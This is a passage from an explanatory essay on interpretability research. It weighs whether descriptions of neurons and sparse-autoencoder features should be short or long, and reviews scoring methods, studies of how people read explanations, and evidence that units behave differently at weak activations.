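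Only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. In the most common case, 55% of pairs, the feature fired on almost all tokens that start with the letter, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with that letter. The extra tokens tended to have the letter near the start. For example, the feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

For these oversized features, the researchers compared five descriptions. Four were simple: the token starts with the letter, has it in its first two characters, has it in its first three, or contains it anywhere. The fifth was a rule written by a language model. On a held-out sample with the same number of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78, the model's rules 0.73, and "starts with the letter" 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, all five had an F1 between 0.55 and 0.65.

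The typical figures suggest what went wrong. If the firing set is 2.7 times as large as the set of tokens that start with the letter, and includes nearly all of them, "starts with the letter" has a precision of about 0.97 and a recall of about 0.36. That description is too narrow, while "contains the letter" is too broad. Over the whole vocabulary, these faults lower the score by about the same amount. The balanced sample lowered the narrow description's score much more than the broad one's, which produced a gap of 0.22 between descriptions that are about equally good. Zhang and colleagues advise scoring descriptions on the whole vocabulary. This is practical for descriptions of single tokens, since a vocabulary is a finite list, but nobody can score a description on every possible text.

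Balanced tests do penalize descriptions that are too narrow. The same researchers had a language model write rules for randomly chosen features. It found a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% passed a held-out test that required a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The rules usually covered only the core of what made a feature fire, which lowers balanced accuracy.

### Harder negatives

When testers cannot score everything, they can pick non-firing examples that resemble the firing ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, had one language model write a one-sentence description of each SAE feature and another use it to predict which excerpts make the feature fire. They scored the same descriptions against random excerpts and against excerpts where the feature is silent but a similar feature of the same SAE fires.

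With the harder negatives, AUROC for randomly chosen features fell by 0.04 to 0.16 in all eight language models studied, whichever of the two explainers wrote the descriptions. With one explainer, descriptions of GPT-2 features had scored 0.753 and descriptions of features from Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, had scored 0.833. Against the harder negatives, the same descriptions scored 0.677 and 0.675, so the gap of 0.08 nearly disappeared.

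That comparison is between models, but the same could happen to a gap between short and long descriptions, or a gap could appear where random negatives showed none. If a tester uses only hard negatives, near misses also look as common as firings, when the true ratio might be nine to one, as for "stop", or one to a hundred.

### Units that do not fire where they should

Low precision can come from the feature rather than the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 short excerpts on which a feature fires, asked it to write 10 new texts of the same kind, and measured the share that made the feature fire, which they call the feature's sensitivity. In statistics "sensitivity" usually means recall, but their measure is closer to the precision of a perfect description,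 because it is the share of fitting texts on which the feature fires.

Most features fired on most of the new texts. In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts on which a feature failed to fire as indistinguishable from its real examples. They rated 83% of genuine examples the same way, so the language model's texts were mostly suitable. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs: 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

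If people can't tell the texts that make a feature fire from those that don't, no qualifier written in ordinary words is likely to raise precision much. A short description of such a feature may be as good as a long one, whereas the "stop" unit benefits greatly from the extra words. A broad description can have low precision in both cases, so a tester who looks only at that description can't tell whether a more detailed one would help.

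Tian and colleagues also tried adding automated descriptions to the prompt. The new texts made the features fire less often. After looking at samples, they attribute this to descriptions that are sometimes too general. The experiment was preliminary, and they give no figure for it. They also left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or that often stopped firing when the excerpt was cut short. For the SAE with a million features, these filters removed 79% of the sample. The results therefore leave out many of the rare and context-dependent features for which extra words might matter most.

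Oikarinen and colleagues point out that when a test generates texts to fit a description, those texts are only a fraction of all the texts that fit it. If the tester treats every other text as not fitting, some texts that do fit will be missing their labels, and the scores will favour descriptions that are too specific.

### Scoring well without the description

A comparison of lengths also assumes that the score depends on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 runs of the fuzzing test (the one with marked tokens) stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The firing examples were 17-token windows, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared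 with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the tool's code and had to infer which version had run. With the marks on non-firing examples placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so it does not depend on where they fall. Non-firing examples had 3.6 marks on average and firing examples had 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

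The simulation score can also reward predictions that are too broad. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it never saw the order of the texts.

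None of this proves that published rankings are wrong. Chen scored 49 features with one model, on the centred windows and on ordinary text cut at random points, and the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In the few stored examples where the position of the mark suggested the wrong answer, the language models rarely gave that answer. But a score of 0.84 is hard to take as evidence of a good description when a rule that uses no description can score higher. Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score next to every description's score. Another check is to give the scorer a different feature's description. On the ordinary text, this cut the average correlation from 0.331 to 0.013, so the correlation in that test clearly depended on the description.

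In the same study, 10 of the 50 firing examples that EleutherAI's current scoring code uses to test each feature are also shown to the explainer. A long description has more room than a short one to repeat details of those ten texts, so the overlap could raise its score without making it more accurate on new text.

### What a small difference in scores can mean

A difference in score between a short and a long description can come from chance or from the score's bias. Chance has a large effect on the score for a single unit. With 50 firing and 50 non-firing examples and success rates of about 80%, balanced accuracy has a standard error of 0.04, so a difference of 0.02 is almost no evidence that one description is better. When Chen scored 105 descriptions of the 49 features, about two per feature, the best-scoring description differed between the two halves of a test set for 25% to 31% of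 features, compared with about half if the choice had been a guess.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out limits on this kind of error. (They swap the names of precision and recall relative to the usage here.) The error in precision depends on m, the number of test inputs that fit the description, and not on the size of the whole test. With 95% probability it is at most

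√(ln 40 / 2m)

The limit on the error is 0.19 with 50 inputs that fit the description, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 740. The limit is cautious, and the actual error is usually smaller. But comparing descriptions of different lengths is awkward, because a narrower description fits fewer inputs, so a random sample measures its precision less reliably.

The limit is looser still when a researcher picks the best of many candidate descriptions on the same data that provides the score, because ln 40 becomes ln(40 × the number of candidates). A vocabulary of 23,000 words gives 23,000 one-word descriptions and 23,000⁵ five-word strings, so going from one word to five roughly doubles the limit. Scoring the chosen description on fresh data removes the extra factor.

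Averaging over many units reduces random error but not bias. Over 1,000 units, the standard error of 0.04 shrinks to about 0.001, and a difference of 0.01 becomes statistically clear. But if the negatives are random, the score hardly changes when a qualifier rules out false matches, so even a very precise average can make useful qualifiers appear to add nothing. If short descriptions then score as well as long ones, the extra words may have been useless, or they may have removed most of the false matches. If long descriptions score better, the result is easier to interpret, since they probably covered more of the firings.

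### What a score needs before it can compare lengths

Before using a score to compare short and long descriptions, a researcher can check that it has these properties:

- It falls clearly when someone makes a correct description twice as broad, at the firing rate of the units in question. A check on common units does not settle this for rare ones.
- The negatives include near misses, and the calculation weights them by how common they are in real text. For the "stop" unit, a tester could check 50 of the 90 other "stop"s and 50 of the remaining 99,900 non-firing tokens. "The word stop" fits all of the former and, most likely, none of the latter, which gives an estimate of 90 false matches and the correct precision of 0.1.
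- It drops to about the level of guessing when the scorer gets another unit's description, and it is well above what any rule can reach from the layout of the test.
- None of the test texts were available to the explainer.
- Precision and recall appear separately, since words that narrow a description and words that extend it affect different ones.

A scorer should also test both descriptions on the same inputs, and the informative inputs are those on which the descriptions disagree. Any difference in precision or recall between "stop" and "stop after don't or can't" comes from the 90 tokens that fit only "stop". The unit fires on none of them, so the longer description is better. If it had fired on 60 of them, the qualifier would have removed 60 true matches and only 30 false ones. A scorer can find such tokens by searching only the text that fits the shorter description, which is a tiny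 part of the whole for a rare unit.

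## Arguments for short descriptions

With a good score and the right test tokens, a researcher can show that "stop after don't or can't" describes the invented unit better than "the word stop". But for most real units, the researcher has to decide how much detail to ask for before any scores exist. The four main arguments for asking for a short description are that readers can't take in more, extra detail is often accidental, short claims are easier to test, and short labels are easier to handle in bulk.

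### Readers can take in only so much

The argument from the reader's capacity has four steps:

1. People can hold only a few items in mind at once.
2. To apply a description to a text, a reader has to hold all of its parts in mind.
3. So a reader who applies a long description will leave some parts out.
4. A part that the reader leaves out costs time and adds no accuracy in use.

Step 1 goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he was cautious about the number and asked whether it was a coincidence that people can also distinguish only six or seven categories. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four. This lower limit applies when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that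 chunk sequences of items*.

The items are chunks, groups that a person treats as one thing. In experiments that *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews, people who could not rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. Capacity also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports capacities of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. People can remember more words than chunks, because a phrase like "small and medium-sized businesses" may be a single chunk for someone who works with them.

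Step 2 is the weak one, because these are limits on remembering things that have gone out of view. A description usually stays on the screen, where a reader can check its parts one at a time. Whether the text stays in view seems to matter. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people judged whether a question-answering system had made a mistake. Longer explanations helped them more than concise ones on screen, but made them worse at the task when read aloud.

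Checking a description part by part still takes time, and two related studies measured how much. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people if-then rules about the diet of an imaginary alien, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants checked whether a recommended meal agreed with the rules. A parallel version used medicines instead of meals. They recruited 600 people and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and kept 367. They also asked participants to predict the recommendation and to work out whether a change in the situation would alter the answer.

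Both teams varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's output, and the number of newly defined concepts. A new concept was an extra line that named a combination, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news". The table shows the estimated change in response time as a range across the meal and medicine versions. The estimates for output terms are the least certain.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
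|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +3.3 to 3.8 s | +1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 to 1.7 s | +1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to 8.4 s | +5.9 to 6.0 s |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −11.8 to 15.3 s | −7.9 to 13.0 s |

Accuracy hardly changed in either study. In the 2018 study, it fell slightly with extra rules and, if anything, rose with new concepts. In the 2019 study, neither extra rules nor new concepts had a significant effect on it. Both teams had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so any difficulty would mostly have shown up as longer response times.

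New concepts therefore slowed readers more than length did. In the later study, going from two rules to ten added about 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The comparison isn't quite fair, because readers could skip the rules that didn't apply but needed every new concept to reach the answer. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because people were faster when the researchers wrote a combination out in full wherever it occurred, even though this made the lines longer.

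For unit descriptions, this counts against any term that a reader has to look up, such as "leporid" or "like unit 12". It counts much less against familiar words such as "don't" and "can't", which are not new concepts in this sense. Their closest equivalent in the table is an extra output term, which adds one or two seconds.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) has more direct evidence that people miss parts of a long explanation. The study split 125 participants into four groups. Three groups saw pictures with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see, while the fourth saw example pictures instead of a list. An interface used the ticks to score four types of scene, and the type with the highest score served as a prediction of a vision network's answer. The median time per picture rose from 17.4 seconds with 8 concepts to 27.5 with 16 and 46.2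 with 32. The share of the concepts in the picture that people recognised fell from 72% to 61% and then 57%. The extra concepts took more time but didn't affect the accuracy of the predictions, which were right about 64% of the time in all three groups with lists. But even the shortest list was longer than most unit descriptions, which rarely contain more than a handful of concepts.

Detail can also distract people from what matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 1,250 people estimated apartment prices, 998 of them with help from a model that used either two features or eight, with its formula either shown or hidden. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions predicted the same price. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which is the human counterpart of a simulation score. Their own price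 estimates were more accurate than those of people without a model, but no more accurate than those of the other groups that had one. The model priced one invented apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high, and people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. The gap nearly disappeared in a later experiment in which the researchers pointed out the odd apartments, which suggests that the visible detail had distracted people from them.

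Evidence on ordinary prose is weaker. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge a language model's answers to reasoning questions. They estimate that people caught a wrong answer 54% of the time when it was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. The intervals are wide (36% to 71% for medium, 13% to 42% for short), and the study used only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so one or two easy questions could have produced the pattern. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor, and more after replies with concrete elaboration. The study did not deliberately vary the length of replies, so harder questions may have led to both longer replies and less understanding.

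These studies support a weaker conclusion than step 3. Readers take seconds on each familiar term and several seconds longer on each unfamiliar one. They miss some concepts even in a list of 8, and a larger share in longer lists. The studies don't show that people ignore the second half of a twenty-word label.

### Extra detail can be an accident of the examples

An explainer usually sees only a handful of texts on which the unit fires. Those texts share some features by chance, and a longer description can include more of them. These details are wrong for new texts, so the longer description fits new texts worse even though it fits the original examples better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish these two kinds of fit and call fit to later data "fruitfulness".

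For example, in the invented data, 6 of the "stop" unit's 10 firings follow "don't" and 4 follow "can't". If an explainer sees five firings drawn at random from a much larger text with the same proportions, there is an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that all five follow "don't". The description "stop after don't" would then fit all five examples but miss 40% of the firings in new text. The risk is higher if the explainer sees the strongest activations and the unit fires more strongly after "don't".

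Allowing longer descriptions also increases the number of candidates, and so the chance that a wrong one fits. Suppose that any wrong description has a 1 in 10 chance of fitting a given firing text, and so a 1 in 100,000 chance of fitting all five. Among 23,000 one-word descriptions, the expected number that fit by chance is 0.23. Among the 529 million two-word descriptions, it is about 5,300. With ten texts instead of five, it drops to 0.05 even for two words. These rates are not realistic, because a language model doesn't try word pairs at random, but they show that the risk depends on the number of candidates compared with the number of examples. A long description that someone wrote before seeing the data has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of fitting by chance as a short one.

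However, "the word stop" also fits all five texts, and so does "any text". If the explainer sees only texts on which the unit fires, no evidence can show that a description is too broad, and the shortest description that fits is the one that excludes nothing. Preferring short descriptions then replaces one mistake with another, which could be worse because automatic descriptions of SAE features already tend to be too broad.

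The remedy is to show the explainer some texts on which the unit does not fire. A single "please stop" on which it does not fire rules out the description "the word stop". Only about 1 in 1,100 of the non-firing tokens is a "stop", so random text rarely supplies such a near miss, and someone has to look for one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish new data that simply turn up from new data that researchers seek out to refute an explanation. Once the examples include near misses, the shortest description that fits them has to contain the qualifier, and a preference for brevity removes only details that are not needed to fit the examples.

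How often real explainers include accidental details is a separate question. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues had a language model write rules for SAE features, most of the rules failed on held-out data, usually because they were too narrow. We would expect this from the argument, but the researchers did not compare long rules with short ones, and a short rule can also be too narrow.

### A short claim can be easier to refute

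Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation of a network is valid only if it makes predictions that could turn out false. They take this from Karl Popper, who held that tests can refute a theory but never prove it. The argument for short descriptions adds the premises that a claim is easier to refute when it rules out more, and that a long description is easier to defend after a test contradicts it, especially if it is a list joined by "or".

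Suppose researchers describe a unit as "stop after don't or can't", then find in a larger text that it also fires on "won't stop". They can add "or won't", and if they next find a firing on "never stop", they can add "or never". The list always fits the firings seen so far, but only because somebody extends it each time. "Stop after a negative word" is shorter than the final list and also predicts firings on phrases nobody has checked, such as "couldn't stop". If the unit fires there too, that is evidence for the shorter description.

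The list is initially no harder to refute than the general rule. If a description claims that a unit fires on all the inputs that fit it and on no others, any input can count against it, however long the description is. "Couldn't stop" tests both descriptions, since the list predicts silence and the general rule predicts a firing. The two differ after the test, because adding two words can make the list fit the result.

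Counting bits limits such amendments. With the word-by-word code from earlier, adding "or won't" takes 29 bits. Locating one unexplained firing in 100,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, and locating two takes about 32. So if the unit fires every time "stop" follows "won't", the amendment is justified only if this happens at least twice in those tokens.

Many short labels, however, rule out very little. "Ideas related to stopping" might or might not cover "quit", "brakes" and "bus stop". If nobody can say which of them fit, no firing can refute the label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this with their own version of "precision", the expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true. A label so vague that a reader would give every text a 50% chance of making the unit fire scores −1 bit per text. A description that lets the reader be 99% sure of each text averages −0.08 bits, though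 each wrong prediction scores −6.6 bits instead of −1.

A description must make definite predictions to be testable, and such predictions often take more words. For example, "stop after don't or can't" is longer than "ideas related to stopping" but far easier to refute.

A description that lists several concepts can also be true. Mu and Andreas judged many of the image neurons they inspected to be polysemantic, and an accurate description of such a neuron needs an "or". A researcher can still test a list by checking each item separately on fresh data. If a neuron is described as responding to "bridges or pianos" but does not activate on new pictures of pianos, the "pianos" item has failed, regardless of how the neuron responds to bridges.

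### Short labels are easier to search and scan

Some SAEs have millions of features. People who work with them search for units on a topic, scan the results and sort them into groups, and longer labels take longer to read. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading 1,000 labels takes 21 minutes at 5 words each and 96 minutes at 23 words each, the average that Zhang and Wang got with a 15-word limit.

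Kondapaneni and colleagues make the same kind of argument about heat maps, and cite Miller's seven items as a reason to show far fewer maps than one per neuron. Their main test compared the maps with regions they had outlined on 300 bird photographs, following an expert identification guide. It did not measure whether people found anything faster.

One objection to short labels is that nobody reads a million of them. At 5 words each, that would take about 350 hours, so software has to do most of the searching, and detailed labels make those searches work better. A keyword search for "can't" will not find a unit labeled only "stop". There are also too few one-word labels to tell units apart. If each of a million features had a one-word label from a vocabulary of 23,000 words, an average of 43 features would share each label, and a reader would have to open all 43 to find the right one. Two-word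 labels allow 529 million combinations, which is enough in principle, but most of them are meaningless.

Storing two versions of a description can meet both needs. The list shows a short label, while the search engine and anyone who opens the entry get the full description. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) gives some support for letting readers choose the level of detail. In a study of chatbot answers, 13 of the 16 participants valued being able to adjust the complexity. When turning it down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted less text. But the argument from scale then supports having a short label alongside the full description, rather than favouring short descriptions over long ones.

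### Whether liking tracks truth

People may also prefer short descriptions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007) for the finding that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. This preference can mislead readers of unit descriptions, because a simple description is often not a highly probable one, and readers may not notice. Someone who compares "the word stop" with a page of top examples will see that every example fits, but won't see the 90 occurrences on which the unit does not activate.

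Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who count simplicity as a virtue, distinguish virtues from "values", the properties that scientists like in an explanation. A reader's sense of simplicity may depend on something other than truth. When Lage and colleagues asked people how easy each set of rules was to use, ratings and response times both got worse with extra rules and new concepts, while accuracy stayed about the same, so the ratings tracked speed. The participants were paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and the researchers point out that finishing faster also meant earning more per hour.

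The apartment study found a similar gap between confidence and use. People who saw the two-feature formula trusted the model's predictions slightly more than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version (by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). The predictions were identical, so the extra trust had no basis in accuracy. Both groups deviated from the predictions by the same amount, so the extra trust didn't change their behaviour either.

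People don't always want the simplest explanation. In *Overlooked factors*, participants saw how many of a network's predictions each size of explanation got right, then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. Some participants said they wanted the most correct option. People seem willing to weigh accuracy against simplicity when they can see how much accuracy a shorter explanation loses, which a bare label doesn't show.

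With longer prose, the bias can be in the opposite direction. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 179 people judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with no explanation, but long explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that they gave a random correct answer more confidence than a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

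*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people agree more with both correct and incorrect answers. One participant complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete".

These texts give reasons for an answer, whereas a unit label only makes a claim, so the results may not carry over to labels. Still, the results make it risky to assume that readers always overrate the short version. A direct test would show people true and false labels of several lengths for the same units, without the units' firing data, and ask how much they believed each label. Until that test is done, a reader's impression of a label is poor evidence that the label is true, whatever its length.

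### Few words, few concepts, or neither

Two descriptions that fit exactly the same inputs make the same predictions about the unit, so neither can generalise better or be easier to refute. The arguments from accidental detail and testability therefore give no reason to prefer the shorter one. These arguments matter earlier, when nobody yet knows how the descriptions will do on new inputs. Even then, they favour fewer conditions and alternatives, not fewer words. For example, "rabbits and hares" is no more likely than "leporid" to be an accident of the examples, and no harder to test.

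The argument from scale supports using fewer words when accuracy is equal, because reading time and screen space depend on the number of words, but only for the label on display. The argument from capacity mainly supports using few concepts, especially few that the reader has to learn. It supports using few words only weakly, and sometimes it supports using more, as when "rabbits and hares" replaces "leporid".

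## Arguments against short descriptions

A preference for short descriptions does little harm when a unit has an accurate short description, but some units may not have one. Even when one exists, explainers usually work from the strongest activations, so their descriptions may fit only those. Readers may also take a short label to claim more than anyone has tested.

### Units with no simple behaviour

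OpenAI asked its explainer for short descriptions and listed this as a limitation of its method, because some neurons may do things that are "impossible to describe succinctly". It suggested that such a neuron could be highly polysemantic, or could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

Some polysemantic neurons can be described in a few words, such as one Oikarinen and Weng found that fires on military ships and aircraft and also on bald eagles. Short descriptions become inadequate when the meanings are numerous or follow no rule. If a unit fires on an arbitrary half of 1,000 mathematical terms, specifying which half takes log2 C(1000, 500), or about 995 bits, which is equivalent to 69 words in the word-by-word code from earlier. Any description much shorter than that must misclassify some of the terms.

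Someone can spell out a concept that people understand but have no name for, as Mu and Andreas did with "vertical rails". Extra words may not help when nobody understands the concept, and examples may work better. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports some evidence for this from SAE features in image models. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predicted which image activates a feature more strongly. In every setting it did better with the feature's top example images than with a text description, although the same model had written the text from such images. So the text left out something the model could use. Part of the gap may be due to the overlays on the images, which marked where the feature was active. A longer text might also have closed some of it. Examples can be ambiguous too. One feature's images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a feature for the tail's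 pose, its prominence, or birds in flight.

It is hard to tell how many units are this complicated, because a low score can also come from a poor description or a poor scorer. Oikarinen and Weng's descriptions, which use up to ten weighted concepts, still predicted activations rather poorly. They believe much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple explanation, but they did not run experiments to separate the possible causes.

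A defender of short descriptions can reply that researchers are describing the wrong units. If a concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts, a long description of one neuron is accurate but not very useful. It would be better to find units that each do one thing and describe those briefly. Oikarinen and Weng suggest SAE features.

But SAE features can be irregular as well. Tian and colleagues describe a known fault called feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't fire on some inputs because a more specific one, such as "algebra", fires instead. If the exceptions follow a rule, the description can still be short, as in "mathematics except algebra". In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a worse case called incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept along an arbitrary boundary. Each seems to have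 a single meaning when inspected alone, but an accurate description of either would have to list its share of the cases, as with the arbitrary half of the mathematical terms. The reply therefore holds only to the extent that researchers have better units, and they can't assume that a feature is simple because it came from an SAE.

### What happens below the strongest activations

The second argument against short descriptions applies even to units that people can describe. It has three premises:

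1. Explainers usually see only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Those inputs account for a small part of the unit's effect on the network.
3. On other inputs, the unit may respond to something different.

If all three hold, a description written in the usual way can leave out most of what the unit does.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the second premise on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They switched off its channels one at a time by setting the channel's activation to 0, and measured how the network's answers changed on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They define a channel's impact on one image as

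impact = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

To calculate ΔAcc for an image, the researchers assign 1 if the network classifies it correctly only with the channel, −1 if only without it, and 0 if the channel makes no difference. They then divide by the number of images that the full network gets right. ΔL uses the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. It is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss on all the images. A positive impact means that the channel helped.

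For example, suppose the full network classifies 40,000 images correctly and has a total loss of 50,000. On one image, the channel turns a wrong answer into a right one and lowers the loss from 1.5 to 0.5. Then ΔAcc is 1/40,000, ΔL is −1/50,000, and the impact is 0.0000225. Each image's impact is tiny, so the important thing is how the total impact is spread over the images.

To measure that, Oikarinen and Weng rank the images by how strongly they activate the channel on average across the picture. Top Impact is the share of the total that comes from the images at the top of the ranking:

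Top Impact = (sum of |impact| over the top images) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so harmful effects count as much as helpful ones. If activation strength made no difference, the top 10% of images would have a Top Impact of 10%. The table gives the averages for the first layer, the last group of layers, and all channels.

| Images counted, strongest first | Share of all images | Top Impact, first layer | Top Impact, last group | Top Impact, all channels |
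|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The first two rows correspond to two automatic methods for describing neurons. MILAN uses the 15 images with the strongest activations, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. A top-15 image has on average 8.6 times the impact of a typical image, but there are too few such images to make up much of the total impact. Even the weaker half of the images accounts for more than a fifth of it.

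These figures need some care because Top Impact measures a channel's impact by setting it to 0, which is a drastic change if the channel is normally on. A channel that outputs about 0.4 on nearly every picture would show an impact on nearly every picture, although it hardly distinguishes between them and a description of its weak activations would tell a reader little. When scoring descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng avoid this problem by using the channel's average activation as the baseline.

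The percentages also don't carry over to SAE features. Kim and colleagues note that typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on any one input. Setting an inactive feature to 0 changes nothing, so a feature's whole impact comes from the inputs on which it fires. But a feature that fires on 1 in 10,000 of ten million texts still fires on 1,000 of them, and the top 15 are 1.5% of those. The weaker firings may well include other meanings. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, quote a warning by researchers at the AI company Anthropic that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations" of their own features.

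For the third premise, Oikarinen and Weng show what two neurons in the last group of layers respond to at different activation strengths. They divided each neuron's activation range, from 0 to its maximum, into eight equal bands and looked up the ImageNet labels of the pictures in each band. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing in the high bands and to dog-like animals in the lower ones. Earlier methods described only its top activations, so they missed the dog-like animals. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, so the single word "bird" describes it fairly well throughout its range.

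Neuron 140 shows that a short description can cover weak activations. A longer description doesn't guarantee that coverage, since an explainer that saw only the 15 strongest pictures for neuron 136 could write a paragraph about slopes, sleds and ski lifts without mentioning a dog. The first remedy is therefore to show the explainer examples from the whole activation range. After that, length is a problem only if the unit responds to several things and the word limit leaves room for one. Oikarinen and Weng also cite earlier work in which people could often make sense of a neuron's very highest activations but soon struggled with a wider range, so a full description may be hard to write and to read.

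A reader who sees a label such as "days of the week" can't tell from it whether it applies only to strong activations. Someone who labels neuron 136 "snow and skiing" can reasonably say that the label describes only those if it includes that restriction, for example "snow and skiing, in the strongest 0.2% of activations". OpenAI interpreted its own scores in a similar way, saying that a score of at least 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

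Restricting the claim also fixes only one kind of error. With a higher threshold, dogs no longer make neuron 136 fire, so "snow and skiing" covers a larger share of the firings and its recall rises. Its precision can't rise, because the same pictures fit the description and no more of them than before can be above the threshold.

### Testing the most confident descriptions

The third argument is that short labels sound more certain than the evidence allows. Huang and colleagues tested this on descriptions that seemed to deserve confidence. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

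They counted any activation above 0 as firing. To test whether a neuron fires on all the inputs that fit its description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. To test whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large collection of text for strings on which the neuron fires, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fits. They checked the results by hand, found that over 95% of the sentences were valid, and excluded wrong or ambiguous ones.

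The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. On average, the neurons did not fire on 36% of the inputs that matched their descriptions, and half of their firings were on inputs that the descriptions did not cover. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day. Another neuron, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, did not fire on "herself".

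The descriptions still did much better than chance. Their average F1 was 0.56, and it fell to 0 when the researchers assigned them to random neurons. Some of the firings they missed may also have been weak, and descriptions based on top examples would be expected to miss weak firings. This does not explain "Thursday", where the neuron did not fire at all.

Among these 300 neurons, which all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate description. The correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1, although a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range of scores. The score is also a poor guide partly because it often does not drop when a description is too broad. Each test uses five random excerpts, which rarely include text that fits the description but does not activate the neuron.

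They also tested whether groups of neurons would match the descriptions better than single neurons. A weighted combination of 16 neurons with similar descriptions, fitted to recognise the concept, had an F1 of 0.73. But 16 random neurons fitted the same way reached 0.69, so similar descriptions were only weak evidence that neurons belong together.

### Testing what the neurons do

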